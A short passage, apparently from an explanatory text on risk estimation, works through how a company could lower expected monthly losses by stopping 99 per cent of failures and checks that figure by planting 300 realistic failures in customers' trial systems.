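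The company can reach $10,000 a month sooner by improving the other factors. With the failure rate still at one in 10,000, it could do so by stopping 99 per cent of failures and reducing the average loss to $100. To support the 99 per cent figure, it could plant 300 realistic failures in customers' trial systems and check that the safeguards stop every one in time. This test would take weeks, but the result would hold only for failures like the ones planted.
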